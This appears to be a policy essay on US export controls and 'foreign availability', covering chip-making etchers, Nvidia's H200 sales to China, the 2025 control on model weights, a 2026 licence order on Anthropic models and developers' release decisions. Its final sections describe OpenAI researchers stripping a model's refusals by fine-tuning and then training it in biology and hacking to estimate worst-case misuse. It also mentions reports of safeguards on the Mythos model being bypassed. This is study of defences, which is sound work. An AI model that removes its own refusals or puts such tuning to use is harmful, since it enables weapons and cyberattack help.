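A chip maker builds a circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, it prints a pattern in a protective coating and removes the uncovered material. Plasma dry etching removes it with an electrically charged gas instead of a liquid. An *anisotropic* etcher cuts mostly straight down, so neighbouring features can sit close together without merging.

The American control required exporters to get a licence before selling China anisotropic machines designed to make features of 65 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or smaller evenly across the wafer. The chips these machines help to make are used in phone networks, radars and satellite links, among other things. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) gave the public 15 days to send evidence. Officials asked for the names of Chinese manufacturers and models,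 production and export figures, and any test results. They also asked how much the control was costing American companies, although cost to exporters is not one of the four criteria.

Officials then went to China, where they visited a company that made etchers meeting the control's technical limits and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) that was using a Chinese etcher. Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination* (2015) on 4 February 2015, and the Federal Register published it five days later. He found that the Chinese machines met all four criteria. He did not name the manufacturer, but trade reports identified it as Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) of Shanghai. The assessment took almost five months from its formal start, about a month longer than Part 768 allows for a decision.

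The visits gave the Bureau better evidence than the brochures and user accounts that Commerce had relied on in the 1980s, because a foundry that uses a Chinese etcher has presumably found that it works. But Hirschhorn published no figures. He cited one producer and one user, and did not say how many machines the producer could build, how long they lasted or how much they depended on American components. He also did not mention the required comparison with the needs of China's armed forces.

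The petitioners had an interest in the outcome. SEMI had given the Bureau its own detailed analysis, and in Semiconductor Digest a senior executive at Applied Materials, a large American equipment maker, called the decision a "big victory" for the industry. Relying on interested parties was normal, since Congress had designed the procedure to work from exporters' claims, but it makes the officials' own visits the most valuable part of the evidence.

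### From the finding to decontrol

The licence requirement remained in force after the February notice. The American control implemented a commitment under the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the Bureau asked the State Department to propose that the other members drop the control too. China does not belong to Wassenaar, and the members had no realistic way to negotiate an end to the Chinese supply.

Exporters got their first relief in May 2015. In its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), the Bureau made the etchers, and the software and technology for developing and producing them, eligible for a licence exception called CIV. The exception let companies ship to civilian buyers for civilian uses without applying first. The Bureau wrote that because China had equivalent etchers, they "no longer warrant CIV eligibility", although the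 same paragraph made them eligible. It evidently meant that they no longer warranted control, which is what it wrote about the software and technology.

Wassenaar's 41 members change their lists by consensus at a meeting each December. They agreed to delete the etching entry in December 2015. The United States deleted it on 20 September 2016 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016), which gives the foreign availability finding as the reason. Full decontrol came more than 19 months after the finding and 26 months after the petition.

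The Bureau may have decontrolled more than its evidence supported. The old entry covered etchers for features of 65 nanometres or smaller, with no lower limit, so deleting it released the most advanced American etchers along with those that resembled the Chinese machine. The Bureau could have lowered the threshold instead, much as Commerce had decontrolled AT-class computers in 1989 but kept the control on faster ones. In May 2015 it did lower one limit, from 95 to 45 nanometres, for the lithography machines that print the patterns. Perhaps Chinese etchers were good enough to justify deleting the whole entry, but Hirschhorn published no evidence of this.

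### The control returns

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau issued new controls on advanced chips, some of the equipment for making them and certain work by Americans (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The rule required a licence for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which included etchers even though the rule did not name them. A year later, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Federal Register, 2023) added more types of equipment to the control list and moved them all into two existing entries, one of which was 3B001, the entry that had covered plasma etchers until 2016. A summary of the additions on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, includes dry etching equipment.

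The new controls targeted machines for making more advanced chips. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau had determined that the newly listed machines were used, with limited exceptions, only for logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or for chips whose transistors stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat. Chip generation names are not direct measurements, so the 16/14 label can't be compared exactly with the old 65-nanometre limit, but it refers to chips several generations later.

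As with the faster computers that Commerce kept under control in 1989, the Bureau could control etchers for 14-nanometre chips even if AMEC's older machines stayed on sale. It did not have to show that China had lost the ability to make etchers for 65-nanometre chips, or use the provision in Part 768 for revisiting a finding.

The law had also become less favourable to exporters, because since 2018 the statute had not required the Secretary to decontrol an item after a finding of foreign availability. According to Baker McKenzie, the Bureau also placed both national-security and regional stability controls on the software and technology for the new equipment. Regional stability controls count as foreign-policy controls, and a finding could not have lifted them, so exporters would still have needed a licence even if a new petition had succeeded. The Bureau tightened the equipment controls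 again in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

### The argument for selling AI chips

AI chips are processors that perform the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. After the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H20, which complied with the limits when Nvidia introduced it. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells a competing line called Ascend.

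Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that leaving China would give Chinese chip makers an advantage, as Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* recounts. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. On this view, Huawei's sales help pay for its next chips, and as more programmers learn its software, it becomes easier for others to give up Nvidia's. Some officials agreed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in July 2025 that the United States should not hand Huawei the entire Chinese market. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, claimed in a Bureau statement of January 2026 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

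Nvidia and its supporters made this case through lobbying and speeches. A petition under Part 768 would probably have failed at the start, because the Bureau controls the most powerful AI chips mainly for regional stability, and Part 768 doesn't cover controls imposed for that reason.

Huang makes one claim about the present and another about the future. If Huawei can already supply comparable chips in the numbers China needs, the American control achieves little. If the control is pushing China to build that supply, it may work now and fail later. Only the claim about the present resembles a foreign availability finding. Congress prescribed negotiation for expected supply, but negotiation is unlikely to succeed when the future supplier is the country under control. The worry that the control will push China to build its own supply is still serious, as India's home-built supercomputers had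 shown.

### How much Huawei could supply

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, could perform about 780 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, according to an April 2025 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia gives 989 trillion for its H200 and 148 trillion for the H20, so the 910C had about four-fifths of the H200's raw speed and five times the H20's. It moved data to and from memory more slowly than either, which matters a great deal when running large models. Chinese developers had also written most of their programs for Nvidia's chips.

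The comparable quality criterion is easier to argue for the H20 than for the H200. Huawei's chip offered more raw calculating speed than the H20. The H200 was faster than Huawei's chip on both measures and came with familiar software, though a speed gap of a fifth is small for this industry.

Huawei's weakness was in production. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His figure may have been too low, because Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official who favours strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year, falling to about 2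 per cent in 2027. His comparison shows how far Huawei was from replacing Nvidia worldwide, but it is less useful for judging availability, which depends on what China needs and not on Nvidia's sales to everyone else.

Some of Huawei's supply was not fully Chinese either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main silicon pieces in Ascend chips for companies secretly acting for Huawei. Each 910C uses two, so that stock could have covered several years of production at Kessler's rate. TSMC is a non-US source, but its factories depend on American equipment, and it had stopped these deliveries once it discovered the customer. Because Washington can cut off this supply, it is weak evidence that the control cannot work.

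### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia announced in July that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

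On 8 December 2025, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of a much better Nvidia chip, the H200, and a similar chip from its American rival AMD, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, officials would review applications case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse. The policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, a rating that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. By that formula the H200 scores about 15,800 and the 910C about 12,500.

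The new policy also had an availability test, but a chip passed only if it was already on sale in the United States. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists further conditions. Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. None of these conditions depended on what Huawei could supply.

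Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November show that the Commerce Department approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). Of these, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military when it received permission to buy 150,000 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). McGuire questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

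Kessler told the House committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He described the number that had reached mainland China and Hong Kong as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). American licensing probably caused some of the delay, since Nvidia said the process took more than half a year. But Commerce had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by May, so by July the main obstacle was probably in China.

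In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In August 2026, China began to admit some chips under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

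Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia had probably not counted most of those as sales that quarter, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price.

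### Why quantity decides the matter

Anyone can copy an encryption program, but an AI chip can do only a limited amount of work. A developer links thousands of chips to train a large model, and nobody else can use them while the training runs. A country with twice as many chips can train more models or larger ones, and run them for more people. A foreign supplier therefore defeats the control only if it can make enough excellent chips.

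| Quantity | Number of chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output, Kessler's upper estimate | 200,000 | 2025 |
| Huawei's planned output of the 910C, as reported by Bloomberg | About 600,000 | 2026 |
| American chips that Alibaba asked to buy | About 950,000 | By May 2026 |
| American chips that Commerce approved for Alibaba | 75,000 | By May 2026 |
| American chips that Commerce approved for all Chinese companies | About 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
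| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| H200s obtained by each of several large Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 | Months before November 2026 |

Alibaba alone asked for more chips than Huawei reportedly planned to make for all its customers in 2026. Alibaba may have asked for more than it needed because it expected its request to be cut, and the committee's records do not identify the chip models. Even so, the request is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies could already get all the chips they wanted at home.

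Some Chinese companies also rented advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and on 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule to stop this. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips after the rule was announced. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell these chips to China, but the Indian Express article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. That evidence is indirect, but American officials had already made similar claims.

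Nvidia could find some support in the legal definition of sufficient quantity, which for China would count only military needs. China's armed forces might need tens of thousands of AI chips at most, and they could presumably get Huawei's chips before other buyers. By that standard, Huawei's output in 2025 may already have been enough. But the United States also restricts these chips to slow China's development of advanced AI in general, which is done largely by civilian companies. If that purpose counts, Huawei's output has to be compared with the needs of the whole industry, and it fell well short of them.

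### When the buyer's government restricts imports

China's low imports of the H200 show little about whether Huawei could replace it. The Bureau accepts a lack of interest in Western goods as evidence of sufficient supply, but the Chinese companies that use these chips wanted them, and their government held them back. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, and a government with that aim might restrict imports because its own industry is not yet strong enough to compete.

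Washington lifted its near-ban in January 2026, and Beijing itself then protected Huawei's market. This weakens the argument that American sales would hold Huawei back. Supporters of sales can answer that the 2022 controls taught China not to rely on American suppliers, and that Trump changed the policy too late to undo this. That is plausible, but if so, allowing sales in 2026 could no longer achieve much of what Huang had promised.

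The import limits also reduced what an American ban could achieve. If China will accept only a few tens of thousands of H200s, refusing to sell them keeps only that many out of the country. This resembles foreign availability because the American control makes little difference, but the cause is Beijing's decision rather than a rival product. Beijing could reverse that decision much faster than Huawei could build another factory. It could also let Chinese companies use the chips abroad, where American rules still mattered, as it did with most of the August allowances.

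## The 2025 US control on model weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first American export control on model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, so companies never had to follow the control on weights. That control is still probably the closest that American export law has come to applying foreign availability to AI, because it would have let weaker closed models escape without a petition or a finding if someone published a better model.

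### What entry 4E091 covered

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. The entry includes a method for estimating that number for a simple model. Each piece of training data requires about six operations per weight, two to produce an output and four to work back through the model and correct it. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion pieces of text.

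Developers also had to count later training, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that closed model. Developers therefore could not stay under the limit by having a large closed model write most of the training data for a smaller one.

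Exporters needed a licence whatever the destination. The Bureau would normally approve exports to 18 places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and normally refuse them elsewhere. Companies based in those places or in the United States did not need a licence if they took specified security measures, and they could then also keep the weights in most other countries, though not in China. The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on chips under US export control. The Bureau believed that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology.

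The Bureau was worried about copies of the weights, so foreign customers could still use even the most advanced models through the developer's online service. Whoever has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The Bureau also warned that a terrorist group with a stolen copy could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that officials would struggle to stop further copying after even one leak.

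### How one open release would move the line

The entry did not cover published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted closed models that were, by the Bureau's measure, less powerful than the most powerful published model.

To apply the second exemption, officials or exporters would identify the most capable published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). They would then estimate how many operations training an equally capable model would take with the most efficient published methods. The control did not cover any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate.

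Suppose an American company has two closed models, one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 5 × 10²⁶. No published model comes close to either, so the company needs a licence to store them in a Brazilian firm's data centre, and the Bureau will probably refuse. If another developer, whether in China or the United States, then publishes a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the company can send its smaller model to Brazil without a licence, but its larger one remains controlled.

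The estimate relied on published methods, not on how the Chinese developer had trained its model. If the developer had used a secret technique to train it with only 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would still move to 3 × 10²⁶. The threshold also could not fall when training became more efficient. If a new method later made it possible to match the Chinese model with 10²⁶ operations, the company's smaller model would stay exempt from the control. The Bureau wanted exporters to have certainty, and a falling threshold could have brought a model back under control after its weights had gone abroad.

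The entry also allowed developers to train published models further, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Bureau's explanation at the front of the same document gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵ instead.

### Differences from the older rule

| | Foreign availability rule | Entry 4E091 |
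|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A submission, or a case that the Secretary opens | Publication of a more capable model |
| Whose products count | Suppliers outside US jurisdiction | Any developer, including American ones |
| Test of quality | Function, technical approach, performance, service life and other attributes relevant to the control | Benchmark results for the published model, converted into training operations |
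| Test of quantity | Enough supply to defeat the control's purpose | None |
| Power to keep the control | Presidential override for up to 18 months, with negotiations | None in the entry, though the Bureau could amend it |

The Bureau imposed this control for regional stability and anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters could not have challenged it under Part 768. But the Bureau put its own availability test into the entry and used the older rule's reasoning to set the threshold. It wrote that weights of models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world and that such models were "available from foreign sources", so controlling them would be ineffective. In that explanation, it did not name the foreign models or compare them with American ones, so it gave less evidence than Commerce had published on personal computers in 1989.

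The new test was also much faster. Commerce's early assessments took 16 months on average, longer than many AI models stay competitive. Under 4E091, an exporter could classify its own model as soon as official guidance appeared. Someone still had to estimate the number of operations, and the rule assigned the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to issue technical opinions. Without an opinion or guidance, a cautious company would have had to ask the Bureau for a classification, which might have brought back some of the old delay.

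By counting American models, the control returned to the standard of worldwide availability, which Commerce had used to defend its computer policy in 1998. This standard is easier to justify for weights than for computers. American firms could stop selling a new computer abroad, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and it makes no difference to those people whether the file is American. Counting American models also meant that one American company could loosen the control on all the others by publishing a strong model.

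One copy of a model's weights can supply everyone, as with encryption software, so the entry needed no quantity test. Users, however, still need chips to run the model.

### Is training compute a fair measure of quality?

The Bureau called training compute, the number of operations used in training, "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Developers set a compute budget before they start, so they can tell then whether a model will need a licence. Compute is also harder to dispute than a judgement of how dangerous a model is.

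However, the evidence the Bureau cited supports a weaker claim than the one the exemption depends on. The Bureau described a general consensus that more compute improves performance *for a fixed model architecture* (the design of the model's calculations). The exemption relied on comparing models from different developers, with different designs, data and training methods. The Bureau also wrote that secret advances let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. In the example above, the company's smaller model might therefore be better than the Chinese one and still be exempt from control, which would matter for security. A developer that used compute wastefully could instead need a licence for a model that was worse than one anybody could download, but this mistake would not affect security.

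The entry uses operation counts to compare closed models with published ones, though the Bureau could have tested both on the same benchmarks. Its own summary seems to describe a benchmark comparison, since it says the exemption covers closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

Benchmarks may also not measure what matters for the control's purpose. The Bureau controlled weights because of concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. A published model could raise the line with excellent scores in mathematics and translation while being no help to someone designing a pathogen, and a closed model freed from control as a result might be much more useful for that. One of the Bureau's examples of danger was a model trained on chemical or biological data, and such a specialised model might take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

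The computer limits of the 1990s became outdated because ordinary machines kept exceeding them. A compute limit could become outdated in the same way as developers use more compute for training, but it can also become too loose. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the capabilities that worried officials in 2025 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the control then does not cover the model, even if nobody has published an equally capable one. The Bureau acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

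### Arguments over the exemption for open weights

Six months before the rule, the Commerce Department had decided against restricting open models for the time being. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA found that open weights let people with fewer resources take part in AI research and development, and that they took some control of the market away from a few large developers. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about specific risks, evaluate it and stay ready to act, which kept open the option of restricting weights later.

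The Bureau cited the report and took the same position in January 2025. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks. With open weights, small research groups could study a model's safety and develop defences, and small companies could build products that leading developers lacked the expertise to make, such as translation software.

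*The Open Weight Paradox*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exemption undermined the control and could only loosen it further, since each better open model would exempt more closed ones. The exemption did work this way, as the Bureau intended. The Bureau reasoned that nobody who could download the best open model would bother to steal a weaker closed one. This is convincing as long as the closed model is also weaker at dangerous tasks.

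The exemption for publication itself is harder to defend. A company with a very powerful closed model could not put a copy in a guarded Brazilian data centre without a licence, which it would probably not get. The same company could publish the weights to the whole world, including the Chinese military, without a licence. The Bureau observed that developers closely held their most advanced closed models. The control would have stopped careless storage and sales abroad, but keeping powerful weights out of the wrong hands still depended largely on companies continuing to withhold them voluntarily, for commercial or other reasons.

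The control also did little to prevent the theft of weights inside the United States. Its security conditions applied to weights that a company wanted to keep abroad, and a licence requirement would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a US server.

The best argument for the control was that it might give officials time. The Bureau wanted the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that officials could understand each generation of models and prepare defences before everyone had it. If published models were a year behind the closed ones, an effective control would give officials roughly a year. If the gap shrank to a few weeks, the exemption would cover most closed models almost as soon as their developers finished them, leaving the licensing system little to protect.

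### The rescission of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither reason concerns foreign supplies of weights. The diplomatic complaint fits the rule's chip limits better than its control on weights, since the chip limits set quotas for many friendly countries.

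Kessler told the Bureau's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reported that the Bureau also planned to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register and write a replacement. The formal notice matters for the legal status of 4E091 because a press release does not repeal a regulation. The official record of the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) links it to an item on the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which shows that a repeal was planned but not that it was completed.

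### New measures in 2026

The Trump administration itself imposed a more drastic control a year later. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring a licence before any foreigner could get its Mythos or Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

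This control covered the access that the 2025 rule had not. Lutnick relied partly on the 2018 Act's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Three days after the letter, Joseph Hoefer observed in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that export law deals with transfers of an identifiable item, which makes it an awkward fit for a service that people can use from anywhere at any time.

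Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Mythos and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same. This was an availability argument, but the letter included no four-part test, deadline or published finding that Anthropic could use to support it. Hoefer noted that the letter was not public and that most accounts of it came from people with a stake in the dispute, so outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic was right. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

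On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The control lasted 18 days. The episode shows that the government can restrict a closed model very quickly without a general rule, and nothing in the reversal suggests that it gave up the power to do so again.

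The administration was more lenient with open models. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for checking advanced models for up to a month before release. Officials finished it about two months later but did not plan to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported, based on leaks, that the system covered only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that posed a national-security risk. Tech Brew suggested that the White House left out open models because a voluntary review would achieve little when users could remove their safeguards, and because it wanted more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Public comments by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, fit the second reason. He said the administration was "extremely interested" in building American open-source AI and wanted the rest of the world to prefer it.

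The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, although officials have signalled that this could change as the technology advances. Forkast objected that this leaves the government reacting too late, because the risks are already in the weights when a developer publishes them. An effective restriction would have to apply before publication, and neither the 2025 rule nor the 2026 framework included one. Such a restriction would probably also face the free-speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised about encryption code.

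## How developers have weighed rivals' releases

No rule bars American developers from publishing weights, so they have decided for themselves whether withholding their own still serves a purpose after a rival's release. No statute defines how to compare two models, and outsiders have no formal way to contest a developer's conclusion.

### GPT-2 and its staged release, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million, but withheld the larger ones and the training data. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts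 on social media.

OpenAI then released the larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the plan as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

In August 2019 two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, the same size as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. They got much of what they needed from OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, much as a Swiss firm had rebuilt the encryption program PGP from a printed book. When OpenAI released the full model, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its original schedule to give researchers a complete example of a staged release.

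OpenAI gave other reasons for feeling able to publish the two largest versions. It had found minimal evidence of misuse, learned about the model's beneficial uses, worked with outside partners, and discussed publication norms with people in other fields. So although rivals had caught up, OpenAI did not present their models as its main reason for the release.

If the students' model was about as good as OpenAI's, anyone who knew where to look could already get the capability during the last three months of withholding. The first six months did delay access. It is hard to say whether that delay was useful, because a lack of misuse could mean that the precaution worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

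*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the decision started a debate among researchers, some of whom still recommend staged release. It also gives the example of Stability AI, which in 2022 first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years, so a leak that early leaves little time for it.

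*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors might then report unflattering results without worrying that the developer would cut them off.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had already released capable open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harm a determined attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model, and how much of that harm was already possible with the existing models.

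Developers of other open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered this inadequate because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. They therefore did the retraining themselves, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

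The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did as well on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, using web browsing and specialist material, and in hacking, using practice exercises.

The comparison group included DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and o3, one of OpenAI's own closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons. The company had already chosen that July to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

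| Test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
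| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing; the other two not included |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | No comparison |

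Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them. They wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but they did not say how much. They left the final judgement of risk to OpenAI's wider review.

### Biology

The troubleshooting test is the strongest evidence that gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. Experts with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory that nobody could find online, then described what would happen if a step went wrong. Both the tuned model and the original beat all the open-weight rivals by a statistically significant margin. The original had no special training, so such training cannot fully explain the result.

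Elsewhere the differences were small, and the method probably exaggerated them. Wallace and colleagues tuned gpt-oss for biology but lacked the capacity to tune its rivals. A well-funded attacker could presumably improve DeepSeek's model the same way, so the real gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. This bias strengthens their conclusion about the rivals.

Other problems could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training set was fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. The model was tested with simple tools, while an attacker might use better software or combine several models. Most of the tests also measured performance on harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, so neither a high score nor low scores on a few tasks would show conclusively whether someone could carry out an attack.

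OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the amount from several biological sources. To check the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the fuller biological data. The two did about equally well on biology. The researchers thought this might mean that an attacker would gain little by adding biological data back, though they admitted elsewhere that restoring the filtered documents could help.

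### Hacking

The hacking tests did not include any open-weight rival, so they cannot show how much gpt-oss added to the capability already available from open-weight models. For hacking, the case for release depended on the model being weak at it. Even with extra training, it did only slightly better on professional-level challenges, a gain within the margin of error. None of the models could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints.

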